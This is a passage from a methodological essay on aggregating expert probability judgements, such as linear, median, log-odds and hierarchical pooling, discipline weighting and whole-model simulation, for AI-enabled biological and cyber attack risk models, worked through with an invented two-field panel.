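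The median depends only on the order of the answers, so it is the same on the probability and log-odds scales, apart from the midpoint when N is even. It also resists typing errors and wild guesses. But on this panel, the machine learning researchers could all change their answer to 50%, or to one in a million, and the median would still be 0.2%. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) describes the median as the most extreme form of trimming, in which every value but the most central gets zero weight. When the outlying values all come from one discipline, that discipline's estimates get no weight.

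Hanea and colleagues suggest that the median's poor results may mean that the outliers it discounts are not usually mistaken, at least after a structured discussion. People who keep an unusual estimate after hearing the majority's reasons may have good reasons of their own.

### Headcount as a hidden weight

Now suppose the organiser had recruited four biosecurity scientists and twelve machine learning researchers. Nobody's opinion has changed, and every expert still has one vote.

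| Equal-weight method | 12 biosecurity, 4 machine learning | 4 biosecurity, 12 machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 1.4% | 3.8% |
| Median | 0.2% | 5% |
| Log-odds pool | about 0.45% | about 2.3% |

The new guest list multiplies the linear pool by almost three, the log-odds pool by five and the median by 25. If s is the share of machine learning researchers on the panel, the linear pool is:

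linear pool = 0.2% + s × 4.8 percentage points

Giving every expert equal weight produces the same result as giving machine learning a weight of s and biosecurity a weight of 1 − s, where s is the share of the experts who work in machine learning. The field with more experts therefore gets more weight, so whoever invites the experts determines how much each field counts.

Often nobody chooses the fields' weights on purpose. An organiser might invite twenty people from each field and get acceptances from 60% of the biosecurity scientists and 20% of the machine learning researchers, which produces the original panel of twelve and four. Such imbalances can easily arise when most invitees decline, as they did in the ransomware study by Murray and colleagues. A missing field gets a weight of zero, as machine learning did in the expert median of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of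 biological risk.

Extra members can also move the result without adding any evidence. If twelve more biosecurity scientists joined the original panel, all relying on the same few papers as the first twelve, the linear pool would drop from 1.4% to 0.9%. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* warns that equal weights leave a pool open to uninformed or malicious forecasters. A company or campaign group could move the estimate towards the number it wanted by getting more like-minded people onto the panel, without persuading any existing member.

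### One average, two peaks

So far each expert has given a single number. Many elicitations also ask for ranges, which an analyst can turn into probability distributions and then pool. Howerton and colleagues, who write about epidemic models, compare two ways of pooling them. The linear pool averages the experts' probability densities at each value. The Vincent average averages the experts' values at each quantile, such as the median or the 95th percentile.

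One of their examples combines a bell curve centred on 100 cases, with a standard deviation of 10, and another centred on 120, with a standard deviation of 5. The Vincent average is a single bell curve centred on 110. The linear pool also has a mean of 110, but it has one peak near 100, another near 120 and a dip between them. Its variance follows a simple rule:

variance of the linear pool = average of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means

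Here that is 62.5 + 100 = 162.5, which gives a standard deviation of 12.7, compared with 7.5 for the Vincent average. The 100 comes from the disagreement between the experts, which the Vincent average leaves out in this example.

Suppose each member of the invented panel of twelve and four gives a bell curve in log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.8, so their 95% range extends about a factor of five in odds on either side of their best guess. The linear pool of these curves has a tall peak near 0.2% and another a third as high near 5%. The lowest point between them is at about 1.3%, almost exactly at the average of the best guesses. About three quarters of the pool's variance comes from the gap between the fields. The Vincent average has a single peak at 0.45% and a 95% range from 0.09% to 2.1%, which excludes the machine learning researchers' best guess.

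The 1.4% figure is a poor description of what the experts think. It is seven times what one group believes and less than a third of what the other believes. A reader who sees only this figure would probably picture a panel that thinks the risk is moderate, though no member does. The figure can still be the right input for an expected-loss calculation if the analyst regards each expert as equally likely to be right.

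Howerton and colleagues argue that the choice between the two methods should depend on why we think predictions differ. The linear pool suits predictions that each describe a possible future, and the Vincent average suits noisy estimates of one underlying distribution. Ordinary disagreement within a field looks more like noise, while a gap between fields that persists after their experts have heard each other's arguments seems closer to two possible futures.

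### Pushing the average towards 0 or 1

Analysts sometimes adjust a pooled probability by moving it closer to 0 or 1, which forecasters call extremizing. A simple version multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor greater than 1.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains why moving an average further from 50% can help. First, random error near the end of the scale is lopsided. An expert whose considered view is 0.2% can err downward by at most 0.2 percentage points but upward by much more, so errors push the mean towards 50%. This doesn't affect the median or, arguably, the mean log-odds. Second, each forecaster knows only part of the evidence and moderates their answer accordingly, while the group knows more. This affects all three averages.

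Satopää and colleagues illustrate the second reason with a basket that contains one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see one flip land heads. The odds that it is the two-headed coin start at 1 to 1. Heads is twice as likely with that coin, so each forecaster moves to 2 to 1, or a probability of 2/3. That is also the right combined answer if both saw the same flip, but if they saw different flips, the odds double again to 4 to 1, or a probability of 4/5. The forecasters report 2/3 in both cases, so nobody can tell from the reports alone whether to extremize.

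Results from the Good Judgment Project, which won the US intelligence tournament, fit this account. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, report that heavy extremizing worked best for large crowds of people who forecast independently. Teams of about fifteen, who shared information, needed less, and teams of superforecasters, who discussed their evidence widely, needed none. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) finds that as forecasters share more information, the right amount of extremizing shrinks and it is more often appropriate to move the average in the opposite direction.

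Panels on AI risk usually resemble the teams more than the crowds, because members of one field read the same papers and, under the IDEA procedure, everyone discusses the evidence before the final round. Evidence from different fields may overlap less, which would favour extremizing if the fields agreed on a direction.

Extremizing also requires a starting point to move the estimate away from. Doubling the invented panel's pooled log-odds treats 50% as that point, as in the coin example, and takes the estimate from 0.45% to 0.002%, or about one in 49,000. That is a hundredth of the lowest estimate anyone gave. But nobody starts from 50% for a biological attack. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) notes that, strictly, extremizing moves a forecast away from a prior probability, which is what one would believe before seeing the forecasters' evidence. If the prior is 0.1%, the panel's 0.45%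 is already above it, and doubling the distance in log-odds raises the estimate to 2.0%. That is a thousand times the result with a 50% prior, and the two fields may well disagree about the prior too.

The 2014 version of *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* proves a general result that favours extremizing. Moving a certain kind of pooled forecast slightly towards 0 or 1 is more likely to improve it than to worsen it. However, the event in the underlying model has a prior probability of exactly 50%, so the proof does not carry over directly to rare attacks. Mellers and colleagues also warn that too much extremizing can have very serious consequences when a few huge events account for most of the total harm and the historical record makes the risk look lower than it is.

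### The defenders' reply: balance the panel

Defenders of equal weights can accept that the number of experts from each field affects the combined estimate and still keep the method. Their remedy is to recruit a balanced panel and publish its make-up. The organiser sets the number of seats for each field before anyone answers, replaces people who decline with others from the same field, and reports how many people from each field were invited, how many accepted and how many finished.

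Setting the mix of experts before anyone answers deals with much of the problem with equal weights, because the organiser can't adjust the mix to suit the answers. If the report also lists each answer with the expert's field, a reader who prefers a different mix can recalculate the combined estimate.

With eight people from each field, the invented panel has a linear pool of 2.6% and a log-odds pool of 1.0%, the same as if each discipline had an equal vote. The median is less stable. By convention it is the midpoint of the two middle answers, 0.2% and 5%, which is 2.6%. One more biosecurity scientist would lower it to 0.2%, and one more machine learning researcher would raise it to 5%.

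The organiser still has to decide what counts as balanced. Equal numbers from each field may suit a question that depends equally on both, but few people would want machine learning researchers to fill half the seats for a question about how often a laboratory procedure fails. Balance also depends on how the organiser divides the fields. If virology, epidemiology, biosecurity and machine learning count as four fields with four seats each, the panel will have twelve people from the biological side and four machine learning researchers. If everyone on the biological side says 0.2%, the panel's average is back at 1.4%.

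## Giving weight to disciplines instead of individuals

An organiser who can't recruit a balanced panel can instead give each discipline a chosen share of the weight. The three main options are to give every discipline the same share, to vary the shares by node, or to calculate them from how much experts differ within and between disciplines.

### Why a twelfth biosecurity scientist adds little

Biosecurity scientists who trained on the same evidence will tend to be wrong in the same direction, and averaging more of them won't correct it. If the errors of any two of n experts have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of this many independent experts:

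effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however large n becomes. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived similar limits in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the formula above for AI systems that grade answers. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) notes the extreme case, in which any number of copies of one expert are worth one expert.

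In the invented panel, twelve biosecurity scientists say 0.2% and four machine learning researchers say 5%. If the variance in log-odds is 2.25 between fields and 1 within them, the estimates of two experts from the same field have a correlation of 2.25 / 3.25, or 0.69. The twelve biosecurity scientists are then worth 1.39 independent experts together, and the four machine learning researchers 1.30. If the panel consisted only of eleven biosecurity scientists, adding a twelfth would increase the precision of the overall mean (one divided by its variance) by 0.3%, while adding a machine learning researcher instead would increase it by 72%.

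These figures depend on an invented correlation, and measurements from real panels give mixed results. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, used studies from Delft University of Technology in which experts had also answered questions with known answers. For each question, they recorded whether an expert's middle estimate was above or below the truth, and calculated how closely the experts' records matched. In a nuclear safety panel of eight, the average correlation was 0.55. If their errors also had this correlation, the eight were equivalent to about 1.6 independent experts. But Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in only 12 of the 26 panels they tested. The low p-values came mostly from panels with many questions, so the other tests may have been too weak to detect dependence.

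*An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017) later examined every study in the Delft database. In studies where experts' judgements were correlated, methods that allowed for the correlation made better forecasts. But one such method, which Kallen and Cooke tried on the nuclear panel, scored 0.0001 for calibration, compared with 0.15 for equal weights (higher is better).

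The case for weighting disciplines instead of individuals depends on whether experts' errors are more correlated within a discipline than across disciplines, and none of this work compares the two. Agreement among experts isn't enough to show that their errors are correlated, and nobody can observe their errors about attacks that have never happened, so the analyst has to judge from the experts' reasons and sources.

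If the correlation is real, ignoring it can leave the smaller group's estimates with little or no influence. *Aggregating Correlated Estimations with (Almost) no Training* (2023) simulates a few independent agents alongside a correlated group of up to thirty. Methods that accounted for the correlations scored a steady 95% or so. A method that is optimal for independent agents fell to 87% when the correlated group was large, because it tended to ignore the agents outside that group.

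### One vote per discipline

The simplest remedy is to give each discipline equal weight. On the invented panel, this produces a linear pool of 2.6% and a log-odds pool of about 1.0%, the same as a balanced panel would. Neither result changes if the organiser instead recruits four biosecurity scientists and twelve machine learning researchers, or forty of each.

The argument for weighting disciplines equally is that the analyst has no particular reason to trust one more than the other. The same argument supports weighting individuals equally, so the choice depends on how correlated experts' errors are within a discipline. Equal weight per discipline is right if those errors are always identical, since additional experts from the same discipline then add no information, and equal weight per person is right if the errors are independent. Most panels are presumably somewhere in between.

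Giving each discipline an equal vote makes individual panelists' votes very unequal. Each machine learning researcher on the panel gets an eighth of the total vote, three times the twenty-fourth that each biosecurity scientist gets. That may be hard to defend to the biosecurity scientists, particularly on a question about laboratory work.

### Letting each field answer its own nodes

A natural response is to weight each field's estimates by the field's relevance to each node. In the invented two-node model, machine learning researchers gave probabilities of 0.8 for useful help from AI and 0.2 for success, and biologists gave 0.2 and 0.02. Using the machine learning researchers' estimate for the first node and the biologists' estimate for the second gives 0.8 × 0.02 = 1.6%.

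This approach is attractive because people answer only the questions they trained for. But the weight on each node can also be split between fields, and the result is sensitive to the split. If each field gets three quarters of the weight on its own node and a quarter on the other, linear pools give 0.65 × 0.065, or 4.2%. If the fields get equal weight on both nodes, the result is 5.5%. An analyst who finds machine learning researchers "mostly" relevant to the first node could defend any result between 4.2% and 5.5%.

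A more serious problem is that estimating either node requires knowledge from both fields. Suppose the two groups agree that there is a 20% chance that AI systems will give attackers detailed coaching, a 60% chance that they will give only textbook-style answers, and a 20% chance that they will give nothing. Machine learning researchers put the probability of useful help at 80% because they count both coaching and textbook answers, while biologists put it at 20% because they count only coaching. The biologists' 2% chance of success applies to attackers with coaching, and they would say 0.2% for attackers with textbook answers.

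The biologists' own estimates then imply that the probability of a successful attack is 0.2 × 2% + 0.6 × 0.2%, or about 0.5%. The relevance-weighted answer of 1.6% is about three times as high because it multiplies the chance of getting any help by the success rate of people who get the best help. Each field gave a sensible answer for its own node, and the analyst introduced the error by combining the answers this way.

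Stricter wording would fix this example, but it can't cover every such difference. Splitting the nodes between fields also leaves nobody responsible for the links between nodes. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI system's abilities tend to rise together, so a system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the next. A biologist who sees only the second node can't account for this.

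Murray and colleagues do the opposite in their AI risk models, keeping the same experts for every node, ideally people who know both fields, partly because estimating one node helps with the others. When they simulate the whole model, each run takes all its estimates from a single expert, so they never multiply an estimate based on one person's idea of useful help by another person's success rate. The shortage of people who know both fields may ease, since Jackson and colleagues expect a working understanding of AI to become more common in other fields.

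Relevance weights make more sense for nodes that belong to one field. Murray and colleagues estimate the risk without AI before they ask how much AI would add. A machine learning researcher can contribute little to an estimate of how often criminals attack hospitals without AI, which is a question for security specialists. To test whether a specialist can catch bad estimates, the team also gave one cybersecurity reviewer twelve probabilities, including three they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. One reviewer is very little evidence, but the result suggests a milder form of the scheme in which one field estimates a node and the other checks the estimate.

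### The hierarchical model

The third way is to estimate how alike the experts in each field are and derive the weights from that. Wilson and colleagues propose a hierarchical model that does this. They treat the experts' answers as data, which a decision maker uses to update a prior by Bayes' rule. For a single event, the model has three levels:

1. Each expert's probability varies around the probability typical of their group: p_expert ~ Beta(n_W p_group, n_W (1 − p_group)).
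2. Each group's probability varies around an overall probability p: p_group ~ Beta(n_B p, n_B (1 − p)).
3. The overall probability p has a prior distribution, which represents what the decision maker believed before hearing from anyone.

A beta distribution is a flexible curve between 0 and 1. n_W sets how tightly experts cluster within their group, and n_B sets how tightly the groups cluster around the overall value, with higher numbers for tighter clusters. Both have priors, so the model can estimate them from the experts' answers. For quantities such as the number of attackers, a similar model uses normal distributions and combines the experts' ranges as well as their best guesses.

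Wilson and colleagues illustrate the event model with synthetic data based on a real elicitation about whether a pump would fail in a flood. Eight experts gave probabilities between 0.33 and 0.49, with a mean of 0.41. Two experts who reasoned differently gave 0.09 and 0.11. The average of all ten is 0.35, and weighting the two groups equally gives about 0.26. The hierarchical model gives 0.30 because it counts the eight as more than one opinion but fewer than eight.

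Someone has to supply the decision maker's prior. If the real decision maker doesn't know enough to have one, Wilson and colleagues suggest a flat prior over the plausible range, which for a probability could be everything from 0 to 1. In the pump example, they tried priors with means from 0.05 to 0.5. The result stayed close to the prior when they assumed loose clusters, but the prior hardly mattered when they assumed tight ones.

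The pump settings would not suit a rare attack. In those settings n_W is about 10, which implies that half the members of a group centred on 0.2% should give probabilities below one in a trillion. Working in log-odds with normal distributions avoids this problem and makes the weights simple enough to calculate by hand.

### Deriving a field's weight

Call the standard deviation between fields τ and the standard deviation within a field σ, both in log-odds. The mean answer from a field with n experts has three parts:

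field's mean answer = overall mean + field's deviation + average of n individual deviations

The field's deviation has variance τ². The individual deviations partly cancel, so their average has variance σ²/n. The field's mean answer therefore has variance τ² + σ²/n around the overall mean.

Now combine two fields whose mean answers have variances V₁ and V₂, with weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second. The variance of the combination is w²V₁ + (1 − w)²V₂. It is smallest when wV₁ = (1 − w)V₂, so each field's weight should be inversely proportional to its variance:

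weight of a field ∝ 1 / (τ² + σ²/n)

Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016) use the same weights to combine two clinical trials in *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity*. A field's weight is proportional to n when τ is zero, so every expert counts equally, but n stops mattering when τ is very large, and every field then gets equal weight. These extremes are the two simpler schemes. In between, a field's weight is proportional to its effective number of experts.

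The members of each invented field all give the same answer, so they provide no information about σ, and the analyst has to assume a value. With σ = 1, about 95% of a field's members would be within a factor of seven of the field's typical odds. The table shows the results for the original panel and for one with the numbers reversed.

| τ | Machine learning's weight, original panel | Result, 12 biosecurity and 4 machine learning | Result, 4 biosecurity and 12 machine learning |
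|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.45% | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 46% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| 1.5 | 48% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Very large | 50% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

At τ = 0.2, the guest list still changes the answer by a factor of almost four. At τ = 1.5 it hardly matters.

These results ignore the decision maker's prior, which would enter the calculation like one more field. If τ is 1.5 and the prior for the overall log-odds has a standard deviation of 2, a prior centred on 0.1% lowers the original panel's result from 1.0% to 0.6%, while one centred on 50% raises it to 2.8%. So a supposedly neutral prior can change the answer a lot when the attack is rare and the panel has only two fields.

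### More experts do not close the gap

The analyst can also use the weights to calculate how precise the combined answer is. Its variance is one divided by the sum of the fields' weights before the analyst scales them to add up to 100%. At τ = 1.5, the original panel gives a 95% interval of 0.11% to 7.7% for the overall mean. With unlimited experts from both fields, the interval would still be 0.13% to 7.6%.

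This is because recruiting reduces σ²/n but not τ². *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) similarly divides a group's error into a part that shrinks with the number of experts and a constant part due to their correlation. It also finds that, when experts form clusters with opposing views, the error tends to fall as the number of clusters rises. On the invented panel, one expert from a third field would narrow the interval more than any number of extra biosecurity scientists and machine learning researchers. This assumes the new field's errors are independent of the other two fields'. An organiser should check this before inviting, say, epidemiologists who work from the same papers as the biosecurity scientists.

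The 1.0% figure is the interval's midpoint in log-odds. The interval is so wide that averaging the probability over the whole distribution gives a higher figure, about 1.7%, because high values raise the average more than low values lower it. Wilson and colleagues report this kind of average for events, and expected losses should also be calculated from it.

They consider it an advantage that the uncertainty doesn't vanish as the number of experts grows. They also interpret the combined distribution as describing the population of experts, not directly the world. If experts in every field share the same wrong belief, the combined estimate can be wrong even when τ is small and the interval is narrow.

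### What two fields can reveal about τ

The weights depend on τ, and two fields provide only one gap from which to estimate it. Friede and colleagues give the standard estimate for two groups:

τ² = ((y₁ − y₂)² − s₁² − s₂²) / 2, or zero if this is negative

Here y₁ and y₂ are the groups' mean answers, and s₁² and s₂² are the parts of their variance due to individuals, which are 1/12 and 1/4 on the invented panel. The gap is 3.27, so the estimate of τ is about 2.3, but a 95% confidence interval based on this one gap runs from about 1 to more than 70. The panel provides evidence against τ = 0.2, which would make such a gap extremely unlikely if σ is 1, but almost no evidence about how large τ might be. If the fields' odds differed by only a factor of three, the estimate would be 0.7 and the interval would include zero.

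Estimates of τ from two groups are also often zero. In simulations by Friede and colleagues with a true τ of 1, the standard estimate was exactly zero in 8% to 29% of cases, depending on the sizes of the trials. It was zero in four of their five real examples. An analyst who accepted a zero estimate would unintentionally go back to giving each expert equal weight.

A Bayesian analyst can avoid this by putting a prior on τ, but the result then depends mostly on that prior. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020) warns that the prior's exact form can become crucial when there are few studies. Three priors from the medical literature illustrate this on the invented panel. Friede and colleagues use the first two, which are half-normal distributions (the right-hand half of a bell curve) with scales of 0.5 and 1. The third, from *Meta-analysis of few small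 studies in orphan diseases* (2016), is flat between 0 and 4.

| Prior for τ | Median τ after seeing the panel | Combined estimate at that τ | 95% interval at that τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | about 1.0 | 0.9% | 0.2% to 3.9% |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | about 1.5 | 1.0% | 0.1% to 7.7% |
| Flat from 0 to 4 | about 2.5 | 1.0% | 0.03% to 25% |

The estimates are almost identical, because any τ above 1 gives the fields nearly equal weight. The intervals are very different, though, and a regulator may well care about the top of the interval. The medical papers call a τ of 1 large and a τ of 2 very large, and describe the flat prior as unrealistic in most cases. But those labels come from trials of the same treatment, and they don't obviously apply to virologists and programmers guessing about an attack that has never happened.

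*The Quantification of Replicability* (2026), which addresses the same problem in laboratory studies, describes two ways to choose a prior. One is to ask how far apart two comparable studies could be. For a risk model, the analyst could ask before the elicitation how far apart two fields' odds could plausibly be. If the odds would differ by no more than a factor of 10 in 95% of cases, τ is about 0.8. For a factor of 100, it is about 1.7.

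The other way is to learn from many similar comparisons. A risk model with ten nodes provides ten gaps between the same two fields, which allow a much better estimate of τ than one gap does. The ten gaps are not independent, though. If machine learning researchers are generally more worried than biologists, they will give higher answers at most nodes. *Probability aggregation in time-series* had better data, because it estimated its group biases from 166 political questions with known outcomes. We don't yet have comparable outcomes for AI-enabled attacks.

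### How the hierarchical model has performed

Wilson and colleagues tested their method on 45 studies from the Delft database, on subjects including nuclear safety, banking and volcanoes. They compared it with an equal-weight linear pool, a randomly chosen expert, and the "classical method", which weights experts by past accuracy. They measured performance with the log score, which is higher when a distribution puts more probability near the true answer.

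The hierarchical method scored higher in most studies in all three comparisons. Given these results, Wilson and colleagues put the probability that it is better on average at 0.999 against equal weights and 0.9999 against a random expert, but only 0.66 against the classical method.

This is good evidence for the method in general, but it doesn't test weighting by discipline. Wilson and colleagues left out the groups so they could apply one standard version of the method to all 45 studies. They expect that including groups would have improved the scores, which is plausible, but the test can't confirm it.

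One example, a study of erosion inside dams, did use groups. Its eleven experts were seven engineering consultants, two working engineers from utility companies, and two academics. On eleven questions with known answers, the hierarchical model had an average log score of −0.68, compared with −1.70 for equal weights and −2.78 for the best individual. The model typically put almost three times as much probability density on the true answer as equal weighting did.

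Part of the improvement probably came from wider ranges rather than from the groups, since every expert gave ranges that were too narrow and the model tends to produce much wider ones. Running the model again without the groups would have shown how much the groups contributed. Nobody seems to have shown that adding a discipline level makes estimates more accurate, and the main support for it is the argument about shared errors.

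### Who draws the boundaries

Weighting by discipline shifts power from whoever invites the experts to whoever decides what counts as a discipline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends that panels on biological risk include biosecurity experts, specialists in biological weapons, and biodefence practitioners. Counting these as three fields and machine learning as one brings the linear pool back to 1.4%, just as splitting up the biological side did on a balanced panel. Counting all three as one field and dividing machine learning into researchers who test AI systems and those who build them gives 3.4%.

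The hierarchical model has the same weakness. At τ = 1.5, dividing the twelve biosecurity scientists into three fields of four lowers its result from 1.0% to 0.45%, because the model then treats them as three independent sources that agree. Adding a level that groups the three fields within one broad biological field can fix this. A standard deviation of 0.5 between the three raises the result to 0.9%. But someone still has to decide which fields belong together and choose another standard deviation, which can barely be estimated from the data.

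Grouping experts by their reasons, as Wilson and colleagues did for the pump, avoids arguments about job titles, but the analyst might draw the groups after seeing the answers. In the pump example, the two dissenters made up 20% of the panel but had roughly 36% of the influence as a separate group. An analyst who wanted a lower or higher estimate could look for a line of reasoning that separated the experts whose answers would move it that way. It would be safer to have someone sort the written reasons without seeing the numbers, or to fix the groups before the elicitation.

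People trained in both disciplines are hard to place in any such scheme. Suppose one joins the invented panel and says 1%. With equal votes per discipline, the linear pool is 2.6% if this person counts as a biosecurity scientist, 2.2% if they count as a machine learning researcher, and 2.1% if they form a field of their own, which gives one person a third of the vote. In a hierarchical model, the analyst can assume that this expert shares half of each field's deviation, which at least describes their position accurately. None of these options accounts for the possibility that only this expert can judge both halves of the question without guessing.

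Equal weight may not be appropriate for a small field either. If only one machine learning researcher joins the twelve biosecurity scientists, weighting the two fields equally makes that person's estimate count as much as the average of the other twelve. If the fields don't differ, the combined estimate then has 3.5 times the variance of a simple average across all thirteen people. The hierarchical model reduces the lone researcher's weight from 50% to 11% at τ = 0.2, but only to 42% at τ = 1.5.

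Even that share is justified only if the fields are equally competent. The formula uses the number of experts and the two standard deviations, but no measure of whether a field's members know anything relevant. At a high enough τ, any group with a distinctive opinion would get almost half the weight if it were treated as a field. Deciding to include a field is therefore the most important judgement about its weight, and the analyst should explain what its members know about the question that the other experts don't.

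## Treating each discipline as a rival model of the risk

The weighting schemes so far treat each discipline's answers as noisy estimates of the same quantities. But the disciplines may disagree about how the harm comes about, in which case each discipline's answers to different nodes should be kept together as a set. The analyst can then run the risk model once with each discipline's answers and treat the results as estimates from rival models.

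In the invented two-node model, suppose the machine learning researchers think a chatbot can talk a novice through most laboratory problems, so useful help is common and makes a big difference. They answer 0.8 for useful help and 0.2 for success. The biologists think laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that text can't teach, so chatbots rarely give help that matters and most attempts fail anyway. They answer 0.2 for useful help and 0.02 for success.

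Averaging the answers at each node gives 0.5 and 0.11, which multiply to 5.5%. This pair of probabilities matches neither discipline's view, because both should be low if hands-on skill is decisive and high if it isn't. Averaging the disciplines' totals of 16% and 0.4% instead gives 8.2%.

### One run per discipline

The procedure has three steps:

1. Get a complete set of answers from each discipline, covering every node.
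2. Run the risk model once with each set and keep the outputs apart.
3. If the decision requires a single number, state how likely each account is to be correct and average the outputs with those probabilities as weights.

An analyst who refuses to mix the accounts can stop after step 2 and report the estimates separately. For analysts who continue, the table shows how the combined estimate depends on the stated probability.

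| Probability that the machine learning account is correct | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 8.2% |
| 75% | 12.1% |
| 90% | 14.4% |

The arithmetic is the same as for a linear pool of the disciplines' totals, but a 50% weight now means a 50% probability that a discipline's account is correct, rather than half the influence over the result. That probability is a claim about the world, so people can dispute it and revise it in light of evidence.

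An expert's discipline is only a rough guide to which account of the risk they accept, because people in the same field can hold opposite ones. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives an extreme example on a different question. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, also an AI researcher, thinks it is effectively zero. An analyst could ask each expert which account they find more convincing and group the estimates that way, though some experts will find both partly right.

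### Where the 2.7 points come from

The difference between 8.2% and 5.5% is the covariance between the disciplines' answers to the two nodes. If x is an answer about useful help and y is an answer about success, then:

average of (x × y) = (average of x) × (average of y) + covariance of x and y

The machine learning researchers are 0.3 above the average for useful help and 0.09 above it for success. The biologists are below both averages by the same amounts. The product of the two deviations is 0.027 in each case, so the covariance is 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. With a weight of w on one discipline and 1 − w on the other, it is:

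covariance = w(1 − w)(x₁ − x₂)(y₁ − y₂)

It is zero if the disciplines agree about either node, so the order of averaging and multiplying matters only when they disagree about both.

We can also get 8.2% by updating the probability that each account is right. If we give each account a 50% probability and then learn that some attackers did get useful help, the machine learning account's probability rises to 80%, because it made such help four times as likely as the biologists' account did. The expected chance of success given useful help is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.164. Multiplying this by the average probability of useful help, 0.5, gives 8.2%. Node-by-node averaging keeps the chance of success at 0.11 because it ignores the evidence that useful help provides about which account is right.

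The covariance can also be negative. If the disciplines swap their answers about success, so that the machine learning researchers say 0.02 and the biologists 0.2, their totals are 1.6% and 4%, which average 2.8%. Averaging node by node still gives 5.5%, more than either discipline's total. This could happen if the machine learning researchers defined useful help more loosely than the biologists, since help by their definition would be common but rarely decisive. Covariance tends to be positive when one discipline is more worried about every step, and negative when the disciplines define a step differently.

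In longer chains, modest disagreements can cause a large gap. Suppose a model has five nodes, and at each one the machine learning researchers estimate 0.8 and the biologists 0.4. Averaging the two groups' totals gives 16.9%, but averaging node by node gives 7.8%. If all five nodes were merged into one question, both methods would give 16.9%, so the node-by-node result also depends on how finely the modeller divides the attack.

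Pooling in log-odds doesn't solve the problem. For the original two-node numbers, it gives 3.3% node by node and 2.7% for the totals.

### Why no rule can work node by node

Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, show that the trouble isn't specific to averages. They ask whether an analyst could combine the probabilities in several experts' Bayesian networks one node at a time. They prove that no rule can do this while meeting three modest conditions:

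- If all the experts have the same beliefs, the combined beliefs are the same too.
- The rule doesn't simply copy one expert.
- The result depends only on what the experts believe, and not on how the modeller draws the network.

Their example has two events, A and B. One expert gives A a probability of 0.2, and gives B a probability of 0.4 if A happens and 0.6 if it doesn't. The other expert says 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. Averaging each of these numbers implies a 30% chance that both events happen. The modeller could equally well draw the arrow from B to A and restate the same beliefs as a probability for B and probabilities for A with and without B, but averaging those numbers gives 33.3%. The experts' own probabilities that both events happen are 8% and 64%, which average 36% whichever way the arrow points.

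This matters for attack models because the modeller can often choose the order in which to multiply the steps. In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues note that this order doesn't have to match the one attackers follow.

Pooling whole models also has drawbacks. In another of Pennock and Wellman's examples, two experts both regard two events as independent. One gives each event a probability of 50%, and the other gives them 80% and 60%. The average probability that both happen is 36.5%, but multiplying the average probabilities of the two events gives 35.75%, so the pooled model contains a dependence that neither expert believes in. In general, a network for the linear pool needs an arrow between every pair of nodes, which makes it much harder to read and calculate. Pennock and Wellman propose keeping the experts' networks separate and averaging only their answers to particular questions.

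### How SaferAI combines its experts

SaferAI uses a version of whole-model pooling for its AI risk models. Under the procedure that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025, the analyst first fits a probability distribution to each expert's range and best guess for each node. A computer then simulates the model many times:

1. It picks one expert at random, with the same chance for each.
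2. It draws a value for every node from that expert's distributions.
3. It combines the values according to the structure of the model. If an attack needs every step, for example, it multiplies the probabilities.
4. It records the result and starts again with a new random expert.

The collected results form a mixture of the experts' views of the total risk. Each run uses only one expert's answers, so an expert whose answers are all high produces some runs with very high totals. If the panel were split equally between machine learning researchers and biologists who gave the invented answers, half the runs would give a total of 16% and half 0.4%, with a mean of 8.2%.

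The procedure treats each expert as a rival model, so the number of experts from each discipline still affects the result. With twelve biologists and four machine learning researchers, the mean falls to 4.3%. To give each discipline's account a stated probability, an analyst can change step 1 to pick a discipline with that probability and then an expert within it.

In that panel of sixteen, three quarters of the runs also gave a result less than a tenth of the 4.3% mean. Similarly, in the ransomware model that Murray and colleagues built from human estimates, the mean risk with AI assistance was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results.

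The procedure doesn't fully capture the uncertainty of experts who are themselves undecided between accounts. Suppose every expert thinks the two accounts in the invented model are equally likely. Each would expect the nodes to be either both high or both low, with an average total of 8.2%. But if they report a separate range for each node, and the computer draws from those ranges independently, the average falls to 5.5%. Murray and colleagues avoid part of this problem by asking for estimates at a stated level of AI ability, so uncertainty about that ability can't make the nodes move together. For simplicity, they didn't model other shared causes in the cyber study. They also acknowledge leaving out the link between the probability of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks would probably attract more people.

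### When nobody can answer every node

Drawing all the values from one expert requires experts who can estimate every node. Murray and colleagues expect such experts to be harder to find for biology than for cybersecurity, because biology has less in common with AI and fewer people know both fields.

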